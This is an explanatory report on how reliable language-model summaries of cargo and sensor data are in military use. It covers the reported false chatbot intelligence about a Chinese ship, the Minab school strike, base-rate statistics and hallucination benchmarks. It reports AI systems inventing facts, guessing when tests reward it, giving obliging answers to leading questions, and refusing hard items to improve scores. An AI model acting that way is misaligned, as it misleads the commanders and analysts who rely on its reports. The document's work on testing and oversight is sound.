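# How reliable language-model summaries of sensor and cargo data are, and how they are tested before military use

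## From raw data to a decision: what can go wrong and how error is counted

A language model is trained to predict text, and can also answer questions, summarise documents and draft reports. Armed forces and intelligence agencies give such models ship manifests (lists of a ship's declared cargo), intercepted messages, satellite images and tracking data, and ask for a written account of what the material means. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (Caballero and Jenkins, 2024) describes an early US Air Force project in which a model summarised incoming mission reports for commanders, and a CIA tool named Osiris that gave thousands of analysts annotated summaries of publicly available material. Caballero and Jenkins, who both worked at the Air Force Institute of Technology, warned that even a model used only for summarising could do catastrophic harm in an armed conflict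 if senior officials relied on its summaries. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes US plans to act on a report that wrongly placed nuclear-weapon components on a Chinese ship.

How often language-model summaries are wrong depends on more than the model, because an error can enter at any of the several steps between a sensor reading and an order.

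### From the manifest to the model

In an invented example, a cargo ship's manifest contains the line "40 CTN PUMP PARTS STL 1250 KG", meaning forty cartons of steel pump parts.

The line may be false or vague from the start. Shippers sometimes misdeclare goods, and clerks may shorten a description until it could fit many products. Sensor data can also mislead, since a radar echo may come from waves and a ship can broadcast a false position. Correcting such errors requires a separate source, such as an inspection, rather than a closer reading of the same data.

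Next, software turns the record into text that the model can process. A scanner may misread a digit, or a table may lose its column borders so that one container's weight lands beside another container's contents. In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much file format alone can affect a model's decisions. They saved the same content from each of 1,000 cases, including medical exam questions, patient records and credit-card accounts, as plain text, lightly marked-up text, labelled fields (JSON) and a comma-separated table (CSV). They uploaded every file three times to each of four commercial document services. In 41% of cases, the service's decision differed between at least two formats. On the patient records, average accuracy fell from 93% with plain text to 68% with CSV.

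Part of that disagreement may be ordinary variation from run to run, since with some tables the three identical runs agreed in as few as 11% of cases. The services also ran on older or smaller models (GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Long), and no file held cargo data, so the percentages do not carry over to a current military system. More generally, testers who compare only overall scores can miss the effect of a format, because the errors may fall on different questions while the total stays similar. On the medical questions, one service scored 55% with marked-up text and 57% with labelled fields, but its decisions differed between the two formats in 16% of cases.

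In the next step, retrieval, a search program fetches documents from a database and passes them to the model with the question. The search may miss the one document that matters, or return a record about another ship with a similar name. A missing document is hard to notice because the summary shows no gap where its information should be. Human organisations also overlook documents. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst's note about an Iranian school went unseen before a missile strike. Irrelevant documents also do harm. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) found that models made worse errors in editing a document when they also received files that were on the same topic but irrelevant to the task.

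### How a language model writes

The model now receives the manifest line, the retrieved documents and an instruction such as "summarise this ship's cargo". It produces the summary one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. For each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The program picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) therefore defines a language model simply as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. The probability of a whole text is the product of its steps:

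P(t₁, t₂, …, tₘ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₘ | t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

The manifest influences the result because its words are part of the text so far, which makes "pump" and "steel" far more probable than they would otherwise be. That is why most summaries are mostly right. But the formula has no term for comparing the summary with the cargo, or even for checking the manifest again.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of why models hallucinate, which means presenting as fact statements that neither the supplied sources nor the world supports. They compare writing with the easier task of sorting candidate statements into valid and invalid ones. A model that cannot do the sorting cannot reliably write only valid statements. They prove that, under conditions that usually hold after a model's initial training, its error rate in writing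 is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting, even if the training text contains no errors.

Their argument also explains why models get some things wrong much more often than others. Models learn spelling well because its patterns recur in millions of sentences, but there is no pattern from which to work out a person's birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the theory predicts that a model fresh from initial training will invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives. Grammar and the house style of an intelligence report also follow patterns, but the owner of a particular ship is an arbitrary fact, like a birthday. A model can therefore learn to write in the form of a report long before it can supply reliable facts, and a fluent sentence is almost no evidence that anyone or anything has checked it.

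Developers then train models further, partly to reduce such errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this by rewarding guesses. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, more than an admission of ignorance. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes in its review of explanations for these errors that human raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them. An analyst who asks whether a cargo could be part of a weapons programme may therefore get a more obliging answer than one who asks what the cargo is.

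The error rate can change. The press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (AAP) lists hallucinations among the failures that "have become less common". Many systems can also search, run calculations or reread a source before they answer. These checks help, but readers can't tell from the finished sentence whether the system made one. Alansari and Luqman (2025) point out in *Large Language Models Hallucination* that older language models often produced visible nonsense, which readers caught easily. Most people who ask for a summary want a paraphrase, but Alansari and Luqman also note that a summary that paraphrases its source is more likely to contain inventions than one that copies out the important sentences.

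### Faithful to the sources, true of the world

A summary can fail on faithfulness or on factual accuracy. It is faithful if the sources given to the model support every claim in it, and factually accurate if its claims are true, whatever the sources contain.

Suppose a shipper declares forty cartons of centrifuge rotors as steel pump parts, and the model writes, "The ship is carrying forty cartons of steel pump parts." This summary is faithful to the documents but false. If the model adds that the buyer runs a fertiliser plant, a detail from its training text that none of the supplied documents mentions, that sentence is unfaithful even if it is true. An analyst should still distrust it because they can't tell from the text whether the model invented it.

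Faithfulness and factual accuracy need different tests. To check faithfulness, a tester compares the summary with documents already at hand. Checking factual accuracy requires ground truth, an independently established answer, which for cargo can mean opening the cartons. A summary can therefore score high on faithfulness and still be wrong because the shipper lied, a digit was misread or the search failed to find a document.

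### From the summary to the order

The summary of our invented ship might describe its cargo as steel pump parts, some of a kind that enrichment plants also use, for a buyer with one past link to a military institute. A person or the model itself then has to put the ship into a category, such as "carries weapon components: yes or no". At this step a possible use can be treated as a fact, because "of a kind that enrichment plants also use" gets shortened to "enrichment parts" and a yes-or-no label can't record the uncertainty.

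The next step is formatting the report, and even this clerical work can change the content. Laban and colleagues tested this with pairs of tasks that undo each other. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order, which should reproduce the original. They used real documents from 52 fields of work and scored the match with software written for each field. The three best of their 19 models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4) scored between 94 and 97% after two edits, but had lost a quarter of the content on average after twenty. An urgent report probably passes through few edits, so the two-edit scores are the fairer guide. However, the errors were few but severe, and nothing in the documents marked them. In a cargo report, such an error could be a changed weight or a missing "possibly".

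The commander who reads the final report and gives an order usually sees a heading, a conclusion and a standard layout, but not the manifest line or the search results. If each of six steps goes right 98% of the time and errors are independent, the whole chain goes right only about 89% of the time (0.98⁶). This figure only illustrates how small risks add up, because real errors are not independent and people catch some of them along the way. It also treats all errors alike, although wrongly clearing a ship and wrongly accusing one have very different consequences.

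### Counting errors when the target is rare

Suppose 10,000 ships pass through a region and 10 of them carry illicit components. The base rate, the share of all cases that belong to the class being looked for, is 0.1%. A tool reads every manifest and flags some of the ships. A flagged ship that carries illicit components is a true positive, and one that does not is a false positive, or false alarm. A ship that carries illicit components but is not flagged is a false negative, or miss.

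Analysts describe the tool with three rates:

- Sensitivity is the share of guilty ships that the tool flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of innocent ships that it flags.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged ships that are truly guilty.

A commander who holds a report about one flagged ship needs the positive predictive value. It follows from the other quantities:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

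If 10 of 10,000 ships are guilty, a tool that catches 90% of them flags 9. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 innocent ships, so only 9 of roughly 109 flags, or about 8%, are right. For about 90% of the flags to be right, the false positive rate has to fall a hundredfold, to 0.01%.

| Tool | Guilty ships flagged | Guilty ships missed | Innocent ships flagged | Overall accuracy | Share of flags that are right |
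|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate 1% | 9 | 1 | about 100 | 99.0% | about 8% |
| False positive rate 0.01% | 9 | 1 | about 1 | 99.98% | about 90% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 10 | 0 | 99.9% | no flags |

Overall accuracy, the share of all ships that the tool classifies correctly, is a poor guide here. The tool that never flags a ship scores 99.9%, higher than a tool that finds nine of the ten guilty ships. A supplier could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy for a tool that is wrong about eleven of every twelve ships it flags.

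Analysts may ask only about ships they already suspect instead of screening every ship, and this changes the result a great deal. If one suspected ship in ten is guilty, the tool with the 1% false positive rate is right in about 91% of its flags. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie-detector tests for US security staff, similarly found that the base rate mattered more than either the accuracy of the test or the threshold for failing it. In one example, a person who failed the test had an 81% chance of being deceptive if half of those tested were, and a 0.4% chance if one in a thousand was. A tool's reliability figure therefore means little until the user knows which ships it will read about. Language models make it easy to read every manifest, which encourages their use at low base rates, where flags are least trustworthy.

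The low false positive rates needed for such screening are also hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that a tool's rate is below 0.01%, a tester would have to run it on about 30,000 innocent ships without a false alarm. Sensitivity is hard to measure because there are few known guilty ships to test on. If a tool finds 9 out of 10 known cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to nearly 100%.

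For a tool of given quality, a stricter threshold for raising an alarm reduces false alarms but increases misses. The National Research Council calculated this trade-off for 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, using a test better than any polygraph it expected to see in the field. A threshold that caught 8 of the spies also flagged 1,598 loyal employees. A stricter one flagged only 39 loyal employees and classified more than 99.5% of all employees correctly, but it missed 8 of the 10 spies. The council judged this trade-off unacceptable for screening staff at the US Department of Energy.

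Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With the 8% tool, boarding every flagged ship means boarding about eleven innocent ships for each guilty one. That makes sense only if letting one illicit cargo through would do more than eleven times the harm of boarding an innocent ship. Some officials would say it would if the cargo were nuclear components. Others would answer that boarding the wrong country's ship in wartime could do as much harm as the cargo. The council regarded weighing these harms as a value judgment for elected officials or the people they appoint, and statistics can only describe the tradeoff.

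Doctors follow up a positive result from an imperfect screening test with a better test, and the council advised that a failed polygraph should at most trigger a detailed investigation. A second check also helps with ships. If it has the same error rates as the first check and its errors are independent, it cuts the roughly 100 false alarms to about one and keeps eight of the nine true flags. Independence is hard to arrange, though. A second analyst who reads the model's summary instead of the manifest will repeat any mistake the summary contains.

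## Two reported failures in the Iran war: the Chinese ship and the Minab school

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and journalists have since connected AI with two serious American failures during the war. On the first day, two US cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. That spring, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship, acting on a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear-weapons programme. CNN's sources traced the false claim to a chatbot. The Minab strike began with a database entry that was years out of date, and AI's role in the strike is much less clear.

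### The report about the Chinese ship

Public knowledge of the ship episode comes from one CNN article, which Lillis and Cohen published on 18 September 2026. Their sources were four unnamed people familiar with the episode. Many outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on the CNN article, so their reports are not independent confirmation.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined publicly available information with classified signals intelligence from intercepted communications, and identified the cargo as components for a nuclear-weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

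According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four of CNN's sources said that the US military moved to intercept the ship, two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials examined the intelligence more closely. They found that the analyst had used a chatbot that misidentified the cargo, and they called the operation off. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

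The second use of AI probably did as much damage as the first. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian version that follows the CNN text closely, describes the standard report as a kind of document that military officials trust. That trust is reasonable when an analyst writes the report, because the analyst has to weigh the evidence along the way, but a model's draft gives no assurance that anyone has done so. Officials learned of the chatbot's role only when they looked closely, which suggests that the report did not disclose it prominently.

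AI drafting was no longer unusual in intelligence work by then. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that by mid-April the CIA had used AI to write an entire report without human involvement.

### What remains unknown about the ship

CNN could not establish which tool the analyst used, or whether it was a commercial chatbot or a government system. The difference may be small, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". On 1 May the Pentagon also announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to deploy their technology on classified networks, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Nobody has published the date of the ship episode, so it may have come before or after those agreements.

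If the chatbot really drew on intercepts in government databases, it had access to classified systems, which an ordinary public website would not have. That rules out some tools but doesn't identify the model, so outsiders can't look up the tool's error rate or find out whether anyone had tested it on manifests.

The real cargo is also unknown. As the AFP story in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) points out, CNN specified neither what the ship was carrying nor where it was bound. Several quite different errors would fit the published account:

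- The chatbot may have invented the components, with nothing in any document to suggest them.
- The manifest may have listed a product with both civilian and nuclear uses, and the chatbot may have treated the possible use as a fact.
- A search may have returned a record about another ship or another shipment.
- An intercepted message may itself have contained a false or ambiguous statement, which the chatbot repeated.

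CNN's sources called the error a hallucination. In its strict sense, the word clearly fits the first case but not the last, in which the chatbot would have accurately repeated a faulty source.

Nobody has publicly explained how officials established that the report was false. If they reread the manifest and the intercepts and found no basis for the claim, they showed only that it was unsupported, not that the ship carried no such parts. CNN's account that the chatbot "misidentified" the material suggests that officials knew what the cargo was, but CNN's readers cannot verify this.

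The reporting also leaves out why the analyst asked about this ship. If an independent tip had already pointed to it, the base rate was higher, and a positive answer deserved much more weight than if the analyst was going through the manifests of many ordinary ships.

### Where the retellings differ

According to most accounts, the analyst worked in Special Operations Command, and the manifest information came from Special Operations Command Pacific, its regional headquarters in Hawaii. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) instead places the analyst in the Pacific headquarters. Both could be true, since the Pacific headquarters is part of the larger command. An investigator would need to know where the analyst worked to determine whose supervisors should have reviewed the report.

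The reports also differ on who combined the classified and open material. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst fed the chatbot the mix. In most other versions, including Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, which quotes CNN on this point, the chatbot combined the sources. If the analyst chose the documents, a colleague could have checked the answer against the same set, but if the chatbot fetched them, the colleague would also have needed a log of what it had fetched.

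Other changes make the story sound firmer or more dramatic than the original evidence supports. The Indian Express attributes "entirely false" and "almost started a war" to two people, while Israel National News attributes both remarks to one. Engadget writes that the military nearly attacked the ship, although CNN's sources described preparations to board it. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the ship continued on its commercial voyage. The other versions do not report this, though it is a reasonable guess after the operation was called off.

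### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School stood on land that was once part of a military compound. US military databases still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

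The Pentagon has not released its internal investigation. Most of what is known about it comes from a Bloomberg article based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. According to The Free Press Journal's summary of that article, commercial satellite images showed that walls and separate entrances had divided the school from the military area by around 2017. Images from the following year showed brightly painted structures, a football field and markings for children's activities. In 2019 an analyst recorded some of these changes in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which kept the old label.

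The New York Times had earlier reported that targeting staff used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. But an image from early 2019 should have shown the walls and the football field that commercial satellites had already photographed. The military's image may have been older than reported or less detailed, or the staff may have failed to recognise what was in it, which a newer image might not fix.

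Accounts also differ on whether anyone received a warning. Bloomberg reported that the information never reached the people who needed it, which agrees with The Decoder's account of an analyst's note that went unseen. Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), a Russian-language article, cites earlier CNN reporting that commanders ignored a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date. Both may have happened, but connecting the two databases would have solved only the problem of the unseen note, not that of an ignored warning.

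Staff had little time to look for such problems. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that officials told Bloomberg the administration's order for an overwhelming air assault left less time to finalise targets, and that the Pentagon had cut staff who work on protecting civilians. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Assuming it takes an hour to recheck one target against recent images, rechecking 1,000 would take 125 analysts a full eight-hour shift. Checking the oldest records first would require far fewer analysts.

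### What part AI had at Minab

The AI system, called the Maven Smart System, is made by the US company Palantir. It combines more than 150 data inputs, such as satellite images and surveillance reports, for military planners. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cites a Washington Post report from March that the US used Maven to generate and prioritise targets in the Iran campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

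The public evidence does not establish that an AI system chose the school by itself, as The New Indian Express also stresses. But officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff trusted Maven too much and expected it to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is responsible for data quality.

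If both sides are right, the staff were relying on a check that nobody had agreed to provide. Palantir later built tools to recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to one of Bloomberg's sources. This suggests such a check was feasible, though no one has shown that the tools would have caught the Minab error.

It is not known whether a language model had any part in the strike. Maven grew out of Project Maven, which began with computer vision (software that identifies objects in images), according to the journalist Katrina Manson in an interview for the Carnegie Endowment. Later versions may include language models, but the published accounts of the investigation don't show that one read, summarised or ranked the Minab file. The strike is therefore evidence about old data and misplaced trust in a system, but it can't be counted towards the error rate of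 language models.

### An unsupported claim and an outdated record

A summary that called the Minab site an IRGC facility would have matched the main database entry but still been false. In the ship case, if the chatbot invented the components, comparing the summary with its sources would have exposed the error, because neither the manifest nor the intercepts would have supported the claim.

The two failures therefore need different tests, as the table shows. The table is based on the assumption that the ship error was an invention, which CNN's account suggests but does not prove.

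| Test | Invented cargo | Outdated site record |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each claim with the documents supplied | Catches the error | Misses it, since the record supports the claim |
| Check the date of the newest evidence | Misses it, since the manifest may be recent | Catches it |
| Search other databases for conflicting entries | Catches it only if another record describes the cargo | Catches it if the search covers the 2019 note |
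| Gather fresh evidence | An inspection or a reliable shipping record catches it | A new, detailed image catches it if an analyst reads it correctly |

If the false claim about the ship came from an intercept, the first test would have failed there too, and only a second source about the cargo could have helped.

Each of these tests examines a single report. Before a system goes into use, testers can also plant errors and count how many the system and its users catch. For Minab, they could have loaded Maven with targets whose records they knew to be out of date. Central Command staff expected the system to flag such records, and a trial with a few dozen of them would have shown before the war whether it did. For the ship, testers could have given the chatbot manifests of harmless goods together with intercepts that mention weapons in passing, and counted how often it reported weapon parts.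 They could then have passed the false reports to analysts and counted how many the analysts sent out. No published account mentions a trial of either kind.

### Whose failure was the ship report?

One interpretation of the ship case is that the model was at fault, because it gave a false answer when the analyst asked about a manifest. The remedy would then be a better model, or no model at all for questions of war and peace. CNN's reporting gives this view some support, since one source said that such hallucinations had not been isolated incidents in the intelligence community since the tools spread through government.

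Too little is known about the error, however, to blame the model alone. Without knowing the tool, the question or the documents, outsiders can't tell whether a better model would have answered correctly. The analyst may have asked a leading question, or the intercepts may have been misleading enough that a person could have made the same mistake. The source also mentioned other hallucinations, but didn't say how many there were or out of how many answers, so the error rate is unknown.

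The other reading is that the episode was a failure of analysis and review. The Maritime Executive leans toward this view, noting that companies hold the person who delivers the work responsible for it, and that the analyst did not detect the false result before sending it up the chain of command. The published facts support this reading more directly. In every version of the story, the analyst decided to turn the chatbot's answer into a formal report, and forces prepared to act before anyone had properly checked the cargo. The claim was also easier to check than many intelligence judgments because it concerned one ship and one manifest.

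Some senior intelligence officials, including supporters of AI, told CNN that the tools had put analysts under pressure to produce and share intelligence faster. Several sources thought that young analysts in particular were used to the tools and questioned them too little. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. One of these sources, quoted in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, said, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." Officials also said that no single standard governs how analysts verify AI output. An analyst who skips a check that the organisation never clearly required is therefore only partly to blame.

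Defenders of the current arrangements can point out that a human check worked, since officials looked at the intelligence, found the error and stopped the operation before anyone boarded the ship. The check mattered because the same officials could have let the operation go ahead. Analysts also made serious errors long before they had chatbots.

But the check came very late, with aircraft already in the air, and no one has explained what prompted it. If a rule required someone to reread the sources before any boarding, the system had a real safeguard, although a badly placed one. The outcome owed a good deal to luck if the check happened only because one officer felt uneasy. One success is also weak evidence of how often such a check works. At the usual 95% confidence level, catching one false report out of one is compatible with a check that catches only one in twenty. The sample is also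 skewed, because false reports that nobody catches do not become known as AI errors.

On the available facts, a failure of review is the better supported and more useful explanation. A better model might have avoided this mistake, but a second analyst required to trace the central claim to the manifest or an intercept would have caught an invention by any model or analyst. That check would not have caught a false intercept, so a decision to board a Chinese ship should also have required independent evidence about the cargo.

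### The senators' letter and what followed

Within two days of the CNN story, three Democratic senators asked for investigations of both cases. Mark Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, Jack Reed holds the same position on the Armed Services Committee, and Chris Coons leads the Democrats on the subcommittee that funds defence. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* quotes at length from their letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

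The senators asked that inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government agencies, get unrestricted access to records of the two cases and, according to Report, of any similar cases not yet public. They also asked for more openness about the eventual findings. In their view, the agencies had put fast adoption of AI ahead of effective governance. They criticised the Pentagon's AI acceleration strategy and the withdrawal of a 2024 presidential memorandum on AI in national security.

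The senators cited public reports in their letter and added no evidence about either failure. They wrote cautiously of "potential AI-hallucination" in the ship case, but less cautiously elsewhere that AI targeting platforms had "repeatedly generated spurious outputs", whether from outdated data or from hallucination. For Minab, the public record shows that a human process failed to correct an outdated entry. It does not show that Maven generated anything false from correct data.

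They also wrote that strong tradecraft standards, the intelligence community's written rules for analysis, should ensure that no distributed report contains AI-generated errors. This is a reasonable aim, but no test could show that an agency had met it. An inspector general could instead measure, for example, the share of AI-assisted reports in which a reviewer can trace every important claim to a source.

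The senators linked the two failures to the Pentagon's "harassment" of a leading AI company that did not want its products used in fully autonomous operations. They did not name the company, but the description matches Anthropic. According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), the administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. That dispute has no known connection to the chatbot in the ship case.

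As of mid-October 2026, neither Hegseth nor Clayton appears to have publicly answered the senators' letter, and no inspector general appears to have announced an inquiry into either case. The Pentagon's inspector general had evaluated the department's plan for reducing civilian harm, but that evaluation dates from 13 May, before the senators wrote. Crow and Warren, two Democratic members of Congress, cite it in a letter to Hegseth. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions about the ship.

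The Minab investigation has moved further, though mostly out of public view. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* says that preliminary findings reported in early March attributed the strike to outdated targeting information. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed a review of the intelligence behind the strike. In September, a UN-backed fact-finding mission, whose report is not binding, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both at Minab and in a second strike the same day.

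On 8 October, more than 70 Democratic members of Congress asked Hegseth to explain civilian deaths from US operations in Iran, according to 24sata's *Pentagon nakon izbora sprema izviješće o napadu na školu u Iranu*. A week later, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials intended to hold back the Minab report until after the November elections at the earliest. Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said it was still under way.

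That disagreement could determine when Congress sees the report. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of its completion. The 30 days do not begin while the Pentagon describes the investigation as unfinished. The Senate's draft is also meant to compel the report's release. Negotiators were still working on a common text in mid-October.

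## Testing whether a summary says only what its sources say

If the chatbot in the ship case invented the nuclear components, anyone who compared its answer with the manifest and the intercepts would have found no support for them. Testers make the same comparison thousands of times to estimate how often a model adds claims that its sources don't support. They usually publish the result as a "hallucination rate". It measures only whether summaries are faithful to their sources, so a summary that repeats a shipper's lie passes.

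### How testers arrive at a rate

Testers choose source documents and have the model summarise each one, normally with an instruction to use only that document. In the fullest version of the test, they then split every summary into single claims. A summary of the earlier invented manifest might read, "The ship is carrying forty cartons of steel pump parts, weighing 1,250 kg, to a company that runs a fertiliser plant." That sentence makes at least five claims: the goods are pump parts, they are steel, they fill forty cartons, they weigh 1,250 kg, and the buyer runs a fertiliser plant.

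Splitting a summary into separate claims takes some care, because if the splitter drops a qualification, the tester will check a different claim from the one a commander would read.

Next, a person or an automated grader (a model used to score another model's output) checks each claim against the source and labels it supported, contradicted or not mentioned. The manifest line supports the first four claims in the example and does not mention the fertiliser plant. If the summary had given the weight as 1,520 kg, the manifest would have contradicted it. Added claims are generally harder to catch than contradictions, because the grader has to search the whole source to confirm that a claim is missing.

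The last step is to count the labels. One claim in five is unsupported, so the rate per claim is 20%. The rate per summary is 100%, since the only summary in the test contains an unsupported claim.

### Per claim or per summary

The two rates can differ enormously for the same set of summaries. If a share p of claims is unsupported and errors are independent, the chance that a summary of n claims contains at least one is

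1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of a model's claims are unsupported, each summary contains 20 claims, and errors occur independently, then about 18% of summaries (1 − 0.99²⁰) will contain at least one unsupported claim. A supplier could still accurately advertise that 99% of the model's claims are supported.

Real errors are not independent, since a model that misreads one table may get several claims wrong at once. The share of summaries with an error ranges from 1%, if the errors are clustered as tightly as possible, to 20%, if no two errors share a summary. The error rate per claim therefore only narrows the chance that a given summary contains an error to somewhere between 1% and 20%.

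Length matters for the same reason. If a model puts at least one unsupported claim in 13.6% of its ten-claim summaries, then at the same rate per claim it would do so in about 44% of forty-claim reports. Neither the rate per summary nor the rate per claim reflects how serious an error is, so a misspelt port counts as much as an invented weapon.

### The main leaderboards

Vectara, a company that sells software for searching and summarising documents, has run a public hallucination leaderboard since 2023. It gives each model a set of articles, one at a time, with instructions to summarise only what the passage contains, infer nothing and stay under 20% of the original length. Vectara's own grading model, HHEM, scores each summary as a whole from 0 to 1, without splitting it into claims. Summaries that score below 0.5 count as hallucinated, and the published rate is their share of all summaries.

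By late 2025 the leading models had similar scores, and Vectara replaced its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700 new ones. The new set includes texts of up to 32,000 tokens from fields such as law, medicine and finance, and about half of the articles are difficult, such as pages from an electronics manual. Rates rose sharply as a result. The lowest was 3.3%, for Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest and strongest model, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%. Rates from the old and new sets therefore can't be compared, and anyone who quotes a Vectara rate needs to say which set it comes from.

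Models did consistently worse on the difficult articles and generally worse on longer ones, which suggests that summaries of long technical records may also be less reliable. Because the new set has 7,700 articles, a measured rate of 10% is accurate to within about 0.7 percentage points, apart from errors by the grader. Vectara leaves refusals out of the rate, so a model could improve its rate by declining the hard articles. To account for this, Vectara also publishes the share of articles that each model summarised. Outsiders cannot inspect the articles, and Vectara has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations.

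Google's equivalent, FACTS Grounding, contains 1,719 examples, half of them public, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). Each example has a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request such as a question or a summary task, and an instruction to rely on the document alone. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version with the same examples and new graders. Two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each judge the whole answer and fail it if it contains even one unsupported claim. The score is the average share of answers that pass.

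Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest FACTS score in December 2025, at 74.2%, which means it failed on about a quarter of the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed at 69 to 70%, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1% and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%. Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate was 31%, more than twice its rate on Vectara's articles. The two tests use different documents, tasks and graders, and answers that are too vague also fail on FACTS. A buyer therefore can't look up a single hallucination rate for a model and apply it to ship manifests.

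The people who wrote the FACTS examples were told to avoid requests that need expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning. Reading a manifest can need all three, for instance when an analyst must judge whether a declared weight is plausible for the declared goods. If anything, the scores probably overstate how well the models do such work.

All of these scores are for models that their makers have since replaced. *HALC-Bench*, which the industry analyst Dilmegani last updated in August 2026, is a narrower test that covers models from 2026. Each model receives a very long input, with material spread over its beginning, middle and end, and a question about a figure that the target document does not contain. The test measures whether the model makes up evidence for that figure. GPT-5.5 answered 98.1% correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%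 in a set-up labelled "agentic", which usually means that a model can work in several steps and use tools, so its score is not directly comparable with the others.

This test resembles the ship case more closely than an ordinary summary does, because an analyst who asks which weapon parts are on a harmless ship is also asking for something that isn't there. The best scores suggest that current models can avoid inventing an answer most of the time. But the test has only 204 questions, so a model with a perfect score could still have a true error rate of about 1.5%. The test also covers only one kind of invention.

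An intelligence summary also draws on several documents that may disagree, whereas Vectara supplies a single article and FACTS usually a single document. When sources disagree, whether a claim counts as supported can depend on which one the grader checks. If the manifest lists pump parts and an intercepted message mentions centrifuge rotors, a grader that checks only the intercept will label a summary that reports only the rotors as supported. A faithful summary would report both versions and where each came from, so a useful test would have to require that explicitly. High scores on single documents are weak evidence that a model does this.

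### When the grader is wrong

Checking 7,700 summaries by hand, at ten minutes each, would take one person about eight months of full-time work. Automated graders make large tests practical, but they accept some summaries that contain invented details and reject some that are faithful to their sources.

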